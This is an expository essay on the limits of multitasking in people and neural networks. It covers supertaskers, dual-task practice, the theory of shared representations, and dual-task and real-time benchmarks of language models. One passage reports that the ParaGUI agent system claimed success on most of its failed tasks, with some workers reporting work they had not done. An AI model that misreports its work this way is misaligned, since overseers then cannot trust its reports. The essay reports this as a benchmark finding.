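In 2010, Watson and Strayer had volunteers drive in a simulator while taking a memory test, which also required arithmetic, over a hands-free phone. The volunteers also did each task alone for comparison. Most did worse when they combined the tasks, but five of them, 2.5% of the sample (which implies about 200 people), did as well on both tasks together as on each one alone. The researchers called these five supertaskers and used simulations to argue that luck couldn't explain the result.

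*On Supertaskers and the Neural Basis of Efficient Multitasking* (Medeiros-Ward, Watson and Strayer, 2014), a less impressive follow-up, compared eight supertaskers, including the original five, with eight people who had similar memory scores but had done clearly worse in the simulator when multitasking. These controls had braked more slowly while on the phone, changed their following distance, and done worse on both memory and arithmetic.

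This time, participants lay in a brain scanner. Every three seconds, they saw a blue square in one of eight positions while hearing a letter, and they had to respond when the position or the letter matched the one from a given number of steps earlier. On a measure that subtracts false alarms from correct responses, the supertaskers scored 0.44 and the controls 0.40 with three steps, and 0.72 and 0.75 with two. Neither group scored reliably higher, and the supertaskers were slower, averaging 1,533 milliseconds at three steps against 1,302 for the controls.

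The supertaskers' scans showed less activity in several brain regions that help control attention. Medeiros-Ward and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but they acknowledge that the original classification may have been a statistical error. The scanner experiment didn't include the square task or the letter task alone, so it can't show whether either group did worse when combining them. The supertaskers are therefore good evidence that a few people can do one particular pair of tasks together as well as separately, but weak evidence for a general talent.

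### What practice changes

In March 2026, HealthDay's *Bad news for multitaskers* (2026) reported that people "can't truly do two tasks at once", even after a lot of practice. Less than three months later, Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026) reported the opposite. The experiments behind the two reports are easier to reconcile than their headlines.

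In 2001, Schumacher and colleagues found that practice could remove most of the loss in performance from combining a visual task with an auditory one. In *Effects of extensive dual-task practice on processing stages in simultaneous choice tasks*, Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues (2013) examined which stages of the two tasks become faster with practice.

Faster stages can hide a bottleneck without removing it. Suppose the tone and the circle now appear together, and practice has cut each choice to 50 milliseconds. The volunteer perceives the tone after 60 milliseconds and the circle after 120. The choice about the tone runs from 60 to 110, so it ends before the choice about the circle can begin. Neither task waits and there is no measured slowdown, but the volunteer is still choosing one response at a time. Psychologists call this a latent bottleneck. If the tone comes 30 milliseconds later,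 the choice about it runs from 90 to 140, so the choice about the circle has to wait 20 milliseconds and the slowdown returns.

Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach looked for a bottleneck of this kind in the study that HealthDay covered. Their three experiments had 25 participants in total, according to Particle.news' *Practice Makes Multitasking Faster, Not Parallel, Study Finds*. In Scientific Frontline's account, *Study shows limits of multitasking* (2026), participants judged the size of a circle while classifying a tone as high, medium or low, and practised for up to twelve days. They became faster and more accurate, but small changes to the timing or order of the tasks made them slower and less accurate again. The researchers concluded that the mental processes still didn't run completely in parallel. This finding applies to choosing responses in two particular tasks, and doesn't show that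 people can never do two things at once.

The Georgetown team studied a different effect of practice. Participants learned to tell apart two categories of cars in images that blended into one another, practising mostly at home on a phone or laptop. Particle.news' *Extensive Practice Rewires the Brain to Run Learned Tasks Without Frontal Control* (2026) reports a sample of 11 adults. The team scanned them after about 6,000 trials and again after more than 30,000. According to Lehigh University, where the first author now works, participants also had to sort cars while watching for coloured disks at the edge of the screen.

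Early on, sorting the cars activated the prefrontal cortex. After weeks of practice, an area in the temporal cortex responded to the categories. *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization* reports that this area's connections with the prefrontal cortex had weakened and its connections with motor areas had strengthened. The more the sorting had moved out of the prefrontal cortex, the better people did a second task at the same time.

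This suggests that practice can let a task bypass the bottleneck rather than just pass through it faster. But 11 people is a very small sample for a correlation, and better performance on the second task doesn't show that the two tasks no longer interfered. Making one way of sorting cars more automatic also took around 20 hours of practice. According to the same release, current AI models can't free up capacity in this way to build new skills on old ones, but the experiment it describes included only people.

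*Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* reports that after practice with two tasks, people still performed worse when they had to do three together. People may also partly learn how to manage a particular pair of tasks. According to the "memory hypothesis" discussed in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, practising two tasks together teaches people to prepare both sets of rules at the start of a trial, so they can switch between the tasks faster. The hypothesis predicts that people gain more from practising the tasks together than from the same amount of practice on each task alone.

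### What it would take for AI to match a brain

Brains are good at running many automatic processes at once, such as walking and keeping balance. But when two tasks each need a deliberate choice at the same moment, people usually do one of them later or worse, unless they have practised them a lot. Even then, some of the improvement may be lost if the tasks change.

An AI system therefore doesn't need to make two unrelated decisions at once to match a person. It can make them one after the other, as people seem to, if the delay is short enough for the task. A fair test would measure whether the system keeps moving and detecting changes while it decides, and whether its performance drops more than a similarly practiced person's when it combines two tasks. A system that stops sensing the world while it decides would fail, however good its decisions were. A system that made two difficult choices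 at once without doing worse on either would outperform nearly everyone in these experiments.

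## Why shared representations make simultaneous tasks interfere

The bottleneck model predicts when a response will come late, but it doesn't explain why a brain with billions of neurons has a bottleneck. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues argue in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* that two tasks interfere when both need the same internal representation for different purposes, an explanation that also applies to artificial networks. Tasks often share representations because a network that reuses them learns new tasks faster.

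A 1975 experiment by Shaffer shows this kind of interference. People heard one stream of words while they saw another. With a little practice, they could repeat the spoken words aloud while typing the written ones. But typing the spoken words while reading the written ones aloud remained almost impossible, even after a lot of practice. Both versions used the ears, eyes, voice and hands, so a clash between senses or limbs can't explain the difference.

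According to Musslick and colleagues, the easy version uses two separate routes, one from the ear through the sounds of words to the voice, and the other from the eye through spelling to the hands. In the hard version, taking dictation turns sounds into spellings and reading aloud does the reverse, so each task needs both kinds of representation, but for different words.

### Naming a colour while pointing to a word

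Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, explain the theory with a simpler case. Suppose a screen shows the word GREEN in red ink, above a red button and a green one. A person has to say the colour of the ink ("red") and point to the button that the word names (green). In this theory, a task is a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output, so two inputs and two outputs allow four tasks:

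| Input | Output: speak | Output: point |
|---|---|---|
| Ink colour | Name the colour | Point to the colour |
| Written word | Read the word aloud | Point to the word |

A network that has learned all four tasks might have one group of internal units for colours and another for words, with each group connected to both outputs. Everything in this network is off until a control signal switches on the parts a task needs.

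Each task works on its own. To name the colour, control switches on the colour group and the speech output. The word group stays off, so only "red" reaches speech. To point to the word, control switches on the word group and the pointing output, so the only answer that reaches the hand is green.

To do both tasks together, control has to switch on all four parts. Because both outputs are on, the colour group sends "red" to both speech and pointing, and the word group sends "green" to both. This opens two unwanted routes, reading the word aloud and pointing to the colour, along with the two wanted ones, so each output receives two conflicting answers. Reading is so well practised that the person may well say "green". If the ink were green too, all the routes would carry the same answer and the overlap would do no harm.

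The two intended tasks share no input, internal group or output. They interfere only because the network has also learned other tasks that connect them.

A network with separate representations avoids the problem. It has four internal groups, one for each task, so colour has one group for speaking and another for pointing, and so do words. Control switches on the colour group for speaking and the word group for pointing, and leaves the other two off, so speech receives only red and the hand receives only green.

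With separate internal groups for naming and pointing, the network has to learn to recognise colours twice, because practice at naming them doesn't improve the group used for pointing. With *N* kinds of input and *K* kinds of output, sharing needs *N* groups and full separation needs *N* × *K*. For four inputs and four outputs, that is 4 groups compared with 16.

Sharing also lets a network build a new task from existing parts. Someone who can already read can learn to point to a named button by connecting their representation of the word to hand movements. Buschman's monkeys similarly used one colour representation for two sets of eye movements. Musslick and Cohen cite experiments, unpublished at the time, in which people also seemed to share representations early in training.

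Musslick and colleagues compare the choice between shared and separate representations to road building. Crossroads are cheap and let drivers turn in any direction, but they need traffic signals. An overpass takes longer to build but lets traffic flow without signals. In this analogy, cognitive control (the processes that direct behaviour towards a current goal) is the traffic controller, which holds one task back to prevent a collision. The limit on doing several tasks at once therefore comes from the crossing, not from a shortage of control.

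The same confusion can arise in vision. If one group of neurons represents the colour of everything in view, a red car beside a grey house activates the neurons for both red and grey, with nothing to show which colour belongs to which object. Musslick and Cohen suggest that attention solves this in the same way, by dealing with one object at a time.

### The general rule

The four tasks in the colour-word example can also be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each input on the left, a dot for each output on the right, and a line joining the input and output of each learned task. The lines form a closed loop from colour to speech to word to pointing and back to colour.

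Two tasks can run together without interference only if their lines share no dot and no other line connects the input of one to the output of the other. Mathematicians call a set of lines that meets the first condition a matching, and one that meets both an induced matching. Naming the colour and pointing to the word form a matching, but not an induced one, because reading aloud connects the word to speech. This would be true even if the network had never learned to point to colours.

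Separate representations satisfy the rule if each internal group gets its own dot. The colour group used for speaking then has a line only to speech, and the word group used for pointing has a line only to pointing, so no line connects one pair to the other.

The pattern of connections can matter far more than the number of tasks. A network with 100 inputs, each linked to its own output, can do all 100 of its tasks at once. If the same network learns to link every input to every output, it has 10,000 tasks but can do only one at a time, because the input of any task is also linked to the output of every other.

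Meyer and Kieras (1997) objected that theories of this type are too hard to disprove, because whenever two tasks interfere, a psychologist can propose a new resource that both need. One way to avoid this problem is to measure the overlap between the tasks before testing them together. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) did this with artificial networks in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*.

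Researchers trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks, one task at a time. For each network, they recorded the average internal activity during each task and counted two tasks as sharing a representation if their patterns correlated above 0.8. They used this to predict the largest set of tasks the network could perform at once. The prediction agreed almost perfectly with the largest set it could perform at 90% accuracy.

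But the researchers had fixed some of the connections so that tasks with the same input had to share a representation. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what sharing does, but little evidence of how much sharing a network would develop by itself. The researchers also treated interference as all or nothing in their calculation, while in a brain two tasks may interfere only slightly.

### Does a larger network help?

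Petri and colleagues found that the largest set of tasks a network can run together grows in proportion to the network's size. But when circumstances determine which tasks are needed, the expected number that can run together grows much more slowly, so it is a shrinking fraction of all the tasks the network has learned.

Some of that shrinkage follows from the way they measure it. A request for five tasks can never lead to more than five being done, so the fraction of learned tasks done at once has to fall as the network learns more. A more useful measure is how often two requested tasks conflict. Suppose each task conflicts with five others. In a network with 31 tasks, two chosen at random conflict about 17% of the time (5 out of 30), and in a network with 3,001 tasks, only 0.17% of the time. A larger network therefore does better at a fixed number of random requests if the conflicts per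 task stay constant, but not if they grow as fast as the number of tasks.

In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved a limit on the fraction of tasks a network can run together, which depends on how heavily the network shares its parts, not on its size. If a network has *n* inputs and *n* outputs, each used by *d* tasks, there is always some set of *n* tasks that share no inputs or outputs, of which at most 9*n*/√*d* can run together. With *d* = 8,100, the limit is 10% of the set. Below *d* = 81, the limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, although a particular network can still fall far below it. In networks with more than two layers, the limit falls faster as *d* grows.

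Some patterns of connection cause much less interference than others. *Multitasking Capacity* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) showed that sparse networks can keep nearly half of any moderately sized set of tasks free of interference. No network can guarantee more than half once it contains three tasks in a chain, such as naming a colour, reading a word aloud and pointing to a word, because only one of the two outer tasks can run at a time. The paper also showed that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can calculate the capacity of every network, or even estimate it closely, although engineers can still test particular combinations of tasks.

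### When an ideal learner should share

If separate representations allow more tasks at once, it is unclear why a learner would ever use shared ones. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) treats the decision between them as a choice between an early reward and a larger later one. Its simulated learner could use either kind of representation on each trial and improved at whichever one it used.

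The learner had 1,000 trials, with four inputs and four outputs making 16 possible tasks. Each trial had a 70% chance of requiring one task and a 10% chance each of requiring two, three or four. Every correct answer earned one point. With separate representations, the learner could do all the required tasks at once. With shared representations, it had to do them in sequence, losing *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third and 3*C* on the fourth.

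A simplified calculation compares the points earned with separate and shared representations. Trials have an average of 1.6 tasks, so a learner that has separate representations and makes no mistakes earns 1.6 points per trial. A learner with shared representations works in sequence, which carries a penalty of *C* for two tasks, 3*C* for three and 6*C* for four. Each of these cases occurs in 10% of trials, so the average penalty is *C* and this learner earns 1.6 − *C* per trial.

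Now suppose that shared representations become reliable at trial 200 and separate ones at trial 400, with no correct answers before then. Sharing pays for 800 trials and separation for 600. The two are equally good when

800 × (1.6 − *C*) = 600 × 1.6,

which gives *C* = 0.4. If doing the next task later costs less than 0.4 points, the learner should share.

The general formula for the break-even penalty is

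*C* = 2E[*a*](1 − *S*ₛₑₚ/*S*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹) / E[*a*(*a* − 1)].

Here *a* is the number of tasks in a trial and E means the average. Each *S* is the learner's chance of success on a task, summed over all trials, with later trials counting less if the learner values early rewards more. Sharing becomes more attractive when it speeds up learning more, and less attractive when trials require many tasks at once.

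Sagiv and colleagues report a break-even penalty of about 0.75 for a learner that prefers early rewards and takes twice as long to learn separate representations as shared ones. They call this preference weak, but in their example a point on the last trial is worth only about 7% of a point on the first. Without this preference, the penalty is close to the 0.4 in the simplified calculation.

In further simulations, the learner had to estimate both how fast it would improve and how often several tasks would come up together. It still chose shared representations on most trials across a wide range of settings. That result depends on the assumption, taken from earlier network studies, that sharing speeds up learning. The simulations also left out any transfer between the two kinds of representation. People may start with shared representations and separate them with practice, and the paper cites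 brain evidence from Garner and Dux (2015) that suggests they do.

### A test in deeper networks

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, looked for the same trade-off in a deep convolutional network, a type widely used for images. They placed a simulated drone over an ocean containing whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone received a set of GPS coordinates and a camera image. It could output a position in the image or the name of an object, which again made four tasks:

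| Input | Output: position in the image | Output: type of object |
|---|---|---|
| GPS coordinates | Where the coordinates fall in the image | What the drone expects to find there |
| Camera image | Where the visible object is | What the visible object is |

Doing two tasks at once meant producing both answers in a single forward pass, one run of the network from inputs to outputs. The drone could, for example, identify the object in the image while finding the position of the GPS coordinates. It could do at most two tasks at a time because it had only two outputs.

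In one experiment, the researchers set the proportion of internal units that the tasks shared at 0%, 50% or 100%. Networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when they did two tasks together. Even the network with no overlap made some errors when doing two tasks together after practising them only one at a time, so overlap wasn't the sole cause of interference.

In another experiment, the network learned its own representations. It started with a strong bias towards sharing them between tasks, and the researchers varied how much of its training involved doing two tasks at once, from none to 90%. More of this training slowed learning and made the internal patterns for different tasks less alike, especially in the later layers. All versions were trained on the same examples in the same order, so the separation came from having to produce two answers at once. When a network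 is trained on one task at a time, interference causes no errors for training to correct.

The team also built a program that chose between the two kinds of training over 5,000 trials without being given the penalty for working in sequence, which ranged from nothing to half the reward. Averaged over 15 runs, the program came close to the better of the two fixed strategies, except where they were almost equally good and it needed longer to distinguish them. Random noise in the inputs seemed to favour sharing, possibly because pooling information across tasks is more useful when each input is unreliable.

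Ravi's experiments show that the trade-off also occurs in networks with more than one internal layer. But they used only four tasks in a simulated ocean, and they predate today's large language models, which use a different design called the transformer. Finding out how strongly the trade-off would affect those models requires measurements on the models themselves.

### Copies, larger networks and longer lives

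Musslick and colleagues describe the trade-off as a property of any network that learns, whether biological or artificial, so their theory doesn't imply that AI is worse than a brain at doing several things at once. A brain and an artificial network that share representations between tasks to the same extent should run into the same kind of interference. If one copes better, the explanation must be what it practised, how its parts are connected or how much it loses by doing tasks one after another.

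That delay may be much shorter for a computer. A person who postpones a choice loses a few hundred milliseconds, while a small network on a fast chip may need only a fraction of that for another forward pass. Ravi and colleagues suggest that doing tasks together could be worthwhile on devices with limited power, where each pass uses time and energy. A drone or a robot is more likely to face these limits than a program in a data centre.

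AI systems also differ from animals in how long they can use what they learn. Sagiv and colleagues conclude that the limits on human multitasking may come from the shortness of life rather than from the brain, because a person who spends too long learning has less time to benefit. In the simplified calculation above, extending the run from 1,000 trials to 10,000 lowers the break-even penalty from 0.4 to about 0.03. Developers can train a model once and use copies of it millions of times, so slow training in separate representations could be more worthwhile for them than for an animal. However, the calculation counts only learning speed. If shared representations also help a model deal with unfamiliar cases, a model without them will remain worse at those cases no matter how much it is used.

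A bigger network has room for more separate representations, but the drone experiments suggest that it may not develop them if it practises one task at a time. Giving each task its own copy of the trained network avoids interference more directly, but memory and computation then grow with the number of tasks, as Ravi and colleagues note. Companies already do something similar with language models, using one set of weights to answer many people at once while keeping the activity for each request separate.

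Running copies of a network works best when the tasks are unrelated, such as translating two letters. It helps less when a single agent's tasks affect each other. If one copy of a drone's network sends a command to turn its only camera towards a whale and another sends a command to keep it on a boat, something has to choose between the two commands.

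## Language models given two tasks at once

If shared representations make tasks interfere, language models should be prone to interference, because they learn many tasks with a single set of weights. Several researchers have tested them roughly as psychologists test people, by adding a second task and measuring how much performance drops.

### Counting with a second task

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave a model a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked it to count them. Each item adds to the total, but nothing in the text records the total so far. Taking notes along the way doesn't help much, because the items all look the same and the model can't tell which one a note refers to.

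They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it returns the exact number more often than not. To find it, they test the model on longer and longer strings and look for the length that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. Suppose a model is right at every length from 1 to 20 except 7, and wrong at every length from 21 to 40 except 23. Its capacity is 20, despite the error at 7, because 19 of the 20 answers up to that length are right and only 1 of the 20 beyond it is.

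The median capacity was 50 items, and the best of the 205 models reached 627. Letting models reason before answering didn't raise the median. Dai and Fan didn't let the models use tools, and a short program would count the items perfectly, so these low figures have little practical importance by themselves. But they provide a baseline for measuring how much a second task reduces performance.

For that test, Dai and Fan used Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They put another task before the string and asked for two numbers, the answer to that task and the count. In one version, the model had to follow a chain of entries, each pointing to the next, from beginning to end. In others, it had to apply a rule, such as changing every 3 to a 5, to a row or grid of digits and report how many 5s there would be. The rows and grids were 60% of the size the model could handle when it did only that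 task.

A longer prompt might make counting harder even without a second task, so there were two controls. One was a grid of similar length with its answer already printed in the prompt, and the other was an encyclopedia-style passage with an easy question about it. Because a single measurement of counting capacity can be 20 to 30% lower than others of the same model, Dai and Fan measured each condition five times. The averages, with the share of the solo capacity in brackets, were:

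| Task before the string | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 357 |
| Control: grid with its answer printed | 88 (0.93) | 324 (0.91) |
| Control: passage with a question | 85 (0.90) | 367 (1.03) |
| Pointer chain | 63 (0.67) | 332 (0.93) |
| Rule applied to a row | 87 (0.92) | 387 (1.08) |
| Rule applied to a grid | 84 (0.89) | 291 (0.81) |

The pointer chain clearly reduced Claude's capacity. All five measurements with the chain fell between 62 and 64, and Claude followed the chain correctly every time. But Claude also stopped at 63 in one measurement with the reading control, and at 64 in a separate test of counting alone. The chain may therefore trigger a failure that sometimes happens without it, rather than use up part of a fixed capacity.

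Gemini's largest drop, which came with the grid, is less convincing. Its capacity without a second task varied from 290 to 394 between measurements, and the difference between the grid and the matched-length control could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Over five measurements, neither model did worse with the rule applied to a row than with the controls, although in single measurements the rule had seemed to cut capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude.

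A model can also keep an accurate count while doing worse on the other task, which scoring only the count would not reveal. With the grid, Claude counted about as well as it did with the controls, but it got only 65% of the grid answers right, even though the grids were well below the size it could handle when they were its only task.

Dai and Fan write that their evidence that a second task draws on the same capacity as counting comes from one kind of task in each model, and that it can't distinguish a shared resource from other kinds of interference. They also ran the test on three models with freely available weights, but concluded that this run "does not test the question". Those models solved the row and grid tasks at most 7% of the time, so they weren't really doing a second task. In one of them, the controls alone cut counting capacity almost in half.

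### Remembering an instruction while solving problems

Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People forget more often when they are busy with something demanding. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for the same pattern in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, three language models that are no longer frontier models.

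In the baseline prompts, models had to write a short piece that followed a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a particular phrase. A program checked each response against the rule. Mittal then added trivia questions, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic word problems or a news article to summarise.

Without an added task, the models followed the rule 86 to 89% of the time. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered this rate by 2.5 to 10.7 percentage points, and adding five lowered it by 17 to 19.5. The drop varied widely by rule. With one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with the required phrase fell by 50 points, while success at avoiding commas or certain words fell by at most 11 points in any model. There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the figures for individual kinds of rule are rough.

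Mittal suggests that a ban on commas is easier to follow than a required closing phrase because the ban applies to every word, while the phrase matters only once, long after the instruction. But some of the failures look more like confusion about what the rule covered. One prompt told o4-mini to write a rap about Alexander the Great, finish the song with "Peace!" and add no words after that. It then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap correctly and put the summary below it, which counted as a failure, though many people would have done the same. In one of the clearer failures, DeepSeek was told not to use commas in its response. It avoided them while rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic.

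When Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end, compliance rose to 90–100%. However, these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do and it was clearer which part of the response the rule applied to. Reminders worked much less reliably when there were several rules. Given five rules and three arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed all five rules in 32.5% of responses, compared with 55% when it had no problems.

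The formatting rule could also make the models worse at arithmetic. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Arithmetic task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no formatting rule | 93.3 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| One problem with a rule | 85.9 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| Three problems with a rule | 26.7 | 76.7 | 64.4 |
| Five problems with a rule | 53.7 | 77.8 | 61.1 |

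The drop from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, highlighted in the paper's abstract, is between single problems without a rule and chains of three problems with a rule. Mittal didn't test chains of three without a rule. If a chain counts as correct only when all three answers are right, a model that solves 93.3% of single problems should solve about 81% of chains (0.933³) even with no rule to remember. The score also doubles when the chain grows from three problems to five, so something other than the amount of work must be affecting it.

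On single problems, adding the rule lowered accuracy by about 7 points for o4-mini, 3 points for DeepSeek and 11 points for Llama. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points, and accuracy on trivia hardly changed. The multiple-choice result may partly reflect the scoring. When the scoring program couldn't find a phrase such as "The answer is (B)", it looked for the first capital letter from A to D, which could be the wrong letter if the rule required the whole response to be in capitals.

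### Reading a sentence while adding numbers

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) put the numbers and symbols of addition problems between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6". The model had to solve the additions and then answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence.

Some sentences were plausible, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", and others were not, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". People under mental load tend to rely more on what usually happens than on grammar. After reading the second sentence, they may answer yes to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?", although in that sentence the cocktail did the blending. If models do the same, adding a second task should reduce their accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones.

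One comparison condition used clean sentences, and the other used text with the same additions, which the model could ignore. The second is especially useful because it separates the effect of doing arithmetic from the effect of reading jumbled text.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini relied more on plausibility when they had to do the additions than when they could ignore them. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered nearly 100% of the questions correctly. The other four models generally did worse on implausible sentences whenever the text was jumbled, whether or not they had to do the additions. Their errors seem to be due to the jumbled text, and there is little evidence that the second task made their performance worse.

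Emura and Sugawara also tested people. They recruited 33 but kept the data of only 14, excluding those who did too poorly on one of the tasks. When the text contained no addition problems, these 14 people correctly answered 95% of questions about plausible sentences and 92% about implausible ones. When they also had to solve addition problems, they got 82% and 75%. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 points when people solved the problems and 3.5 when they ignored them, so the second task itself widened the gap by about 3 points. The sample was too small for statistical tests.

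These people lost far more accuracy than o3-mini and o4-mini, even though they had to add only one-digit numbers while the models were given numbers of up to 30 digits. Emura and Sugawara warn that such comparisons are premature, but the result does not support the idea that people combine two tasks of this kind better than language models do.

### Why two tasks in one prompt are not simultaneous

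In experiments on the psychological refractory period, a second signal arrives while a person is still dealing with the first, and the response to the second is delayed. A language model normally receives the whole prompt before it writes anything. It can refer back to either task at any point, no new signal interrupts it, and the experiments above didn't penalise it for being slow.

The model also produces its answers one token at a time. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) adds side tasks to a main question, such as remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears, or multiplying 34 by 26 without showing the work. Each result goes in its own field of the response. The instruction to multiply "in your head" doesn't control when the model does the calculation, so the two tasks may not overlap. The model might work out 884 only when it reaches that field, after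 it has finished everything else.

Each forward pass can nevertheless carry information about more than one task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) gave models prompts containing examples of several tasks and found that their output probabilities reflected all of them. If some examples pair a country with its capital and others pair a country with its language, the model can respond to "Japan" by giving substantial probability to both "Tokyo" and "Japanese". Larger models could combine more tasks. But the model still outputs only one token at a time, and "Tokyo" answers only one of the two questions. A person can speak and press a key at the same moment because the voice and the hand are separate outputs.

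Mittal's comparison with prospective memory therefore fits better than a comparison with the tone-and-circle experiments. The tests on language models measure whether another task makes the answers less accurate. They don't measure whether a model can notice and respond to something new while it is answering, though some newer models that listen and speak at the same time come closer to that situation.

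### Running many copies

Companies can avoid interference between tasks by running many copies of a model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at the same time on its most-used internal platform.

These agents work more like the staff of a company than like one person multitasking. As in a company, the difficulty is dividing the work sensibly and combining the results.

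*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 233 computer tasks, including comparing prices in several online shops and editing folders full of documents. In the paper's system, ParaGUI, a planner model divides each task among up to five workers, which are agents that each operate their own desktop by clicking and typing. Workers can exchange files through a shared folder but can't message each other. When all of them have finished, the planner reads their written reports and either starts another round or gives the final answer.

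In one successful run, a worker opened the shared folder and found five spreadsheets. The planner then gave one spreadsheet to each of the five workers, who marked the months with losses in red.

Yu and colleagues measure the length of such a run by adding up the longest worker's steps in each round. Suppose one worker takes 6 steps in the first round, and five workers take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 20 steps in the second. The run's length is 6 + 20 = 26 steps. The workers take 68 steps in total, so about 2.6 of them are active on average. Across the benchmark, the average was only 2.1. It was about 2.2 for tasks that could be divided and close to 1 for tasks in which each step depended on the one before. The measure leaves out the planner's reasoning time, so a run that is half as long in steps doesn't necessarily take half the time.

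ParaGUI completed 46.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single agent tested, completed 33.5%, and Seed-1.8, the model ParaGUI used for its workers, completed 27.9% by itself. The gain came mainly from having a planner rather than from working in parallel. On a subset of 51 tasks, Seed-1.8 succeeded 17.6% of the time alone and 41.2% of the time with a planner and one worker. With three or five workers, the system solved one task fewer than with one, but using five workers instead of one shortened the average run from 60.5 steps to 33.3.

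ParaGUI completed only one of the ten tasks in which workers had to look up information and write it into one shared document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone also completed one, but in fewer steps. Some of the planner's mistakes on other tasks were also coordination errors. In one shopping task, it told the worker in each store to bookmark that store's cheapest offer, but no agent compared these offers to find the cheapest overall.

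The system reported success in 111 of its 125 failures. Yu and colleagues traced 59 of these 111 to a worker's own mistakes, such as misreading a value, and 33 to errors by the planner in dividing the work or combining the results. In the other 19, a worker reported finishing something it hadn't. The planner could have caught some of these errors by looking at the screens, but it received only the workers' written reports.

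Relying on written reports can also hurt performance when there is only one worker. On OSWorld, another benchmark of computer tasks, adding a planner raised Seed-1.8's overall success rate from 51.5% to 59.1%. But it lowered the rate from 63.0% to 45.7% in the Chrome browser and from 80.8% to 65.4% in GIMP, an image editor. According to Yu and colleagues, work in these programs often depends on what was on the screen a moment earlier, and a written summary doesn't preserve enough of it.

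### One agent with several streams of information

Extra workers help less when events in one activity affect what to do in another. If a pan starts to smoke while a child is reaching for a knife, the cook has to consider both to decide what to do first.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested one part of this ability, keeping track of many changing values. They gave 39 models a long list that assigned a value to each of 46 categories and then repeatedly replaced it. For example, "visual art" might change from impressionism to baroque. The list mixed updates to different categories together, as if they came from several sources at once, and the model then had to give each category's latest value.

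When asked for the latest value in a category, the models were right about 94% of the time on average with three values per category, but only 3% of the time with 300. They did better when asked for the first value, which they got right 25% of the time with 300 values per category. When they got the latest value wrong, they most often gave an older one from the same category, which is a problem for an agent that has to act on the current state of the world.

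Chattaraj and Raj note that people usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts memory of old information more than the reverse. But they didn't test people on this list, and nobody could remember 13,800 assignments. The weakness varies a lot between models. On a score that combines all the list lengths, with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 170 for the latest values and 178 for the first ones, while o1 got 22 and 186. A harness could keep the current values in a table, which would solve the problem when a developer knows beforehand which values matter.

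The experiments on language models therefore don't show that people are better at making two unrelated decisions at once, which people are bad at anyway. People still have an advantage in combining several ongoing activities in one body. A person talking while crossing a street keeps walking and watching the traffic, and a horn can interrupt their sentence and change their next step almost immediately. In ParaGUI, by contrast, a worker that finds something important to another worker's job can't message that worker, and the planner can't change the plan until every worker in the round has finished.

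## Frontier models in games and web tasks that do not wait

The tests that put two tasks into one prompt set no time limit for the language model. In three benchmarks from 2026, a game or website keeps running while the model computes, so a correct action can come too late. Each benchmark also has a version that pauses while the model computes, to separate failures caused by slowness from failures to choose the right action.

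### A keyboard that keeps moving

*Gym-Anything-RT*, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck built at Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 100 small games for mouse and keyboard. In one of them, Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, the player has to enter a code by clicking keys on a keyboard that turns in three dimensions. At the hardest of five levels, the code has eight characters and the keyboard has 32 small keys. The keyboard moves fast and irregularly from the start, and the motion never repeats, so the player can't memorize it. A model that takes ten seconds to locate a key will click where the key used to be.

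Aggarwal and Welleck define a real-time game by three conditions. A player can't succeed by following a fixed schedule of actions without looking at the screen. The last few moments on the screen are enough to choose a good action. And some good actions lose value when delayed because the game has changed, not merely because the deadline is closer. The simplest form of the last condition is *Q*(*H*′, *a*) < *Q*(*H*, *a*), where *Q*(*H*, *a*) is the expected result of taking action *a* in situation *H*, and *H*′ is the same situation a moment later. On the moving keyboard, for example, clicking a certain point enters the right character now but nothing a second later.

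Agents running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, wrote the games. Other agents checked them, looked for ways a player could avoid acting in real time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, and rewrote or revised 87 of the 100 games. A low score on this benchmark therefore shows what happens when slowness causes problems, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

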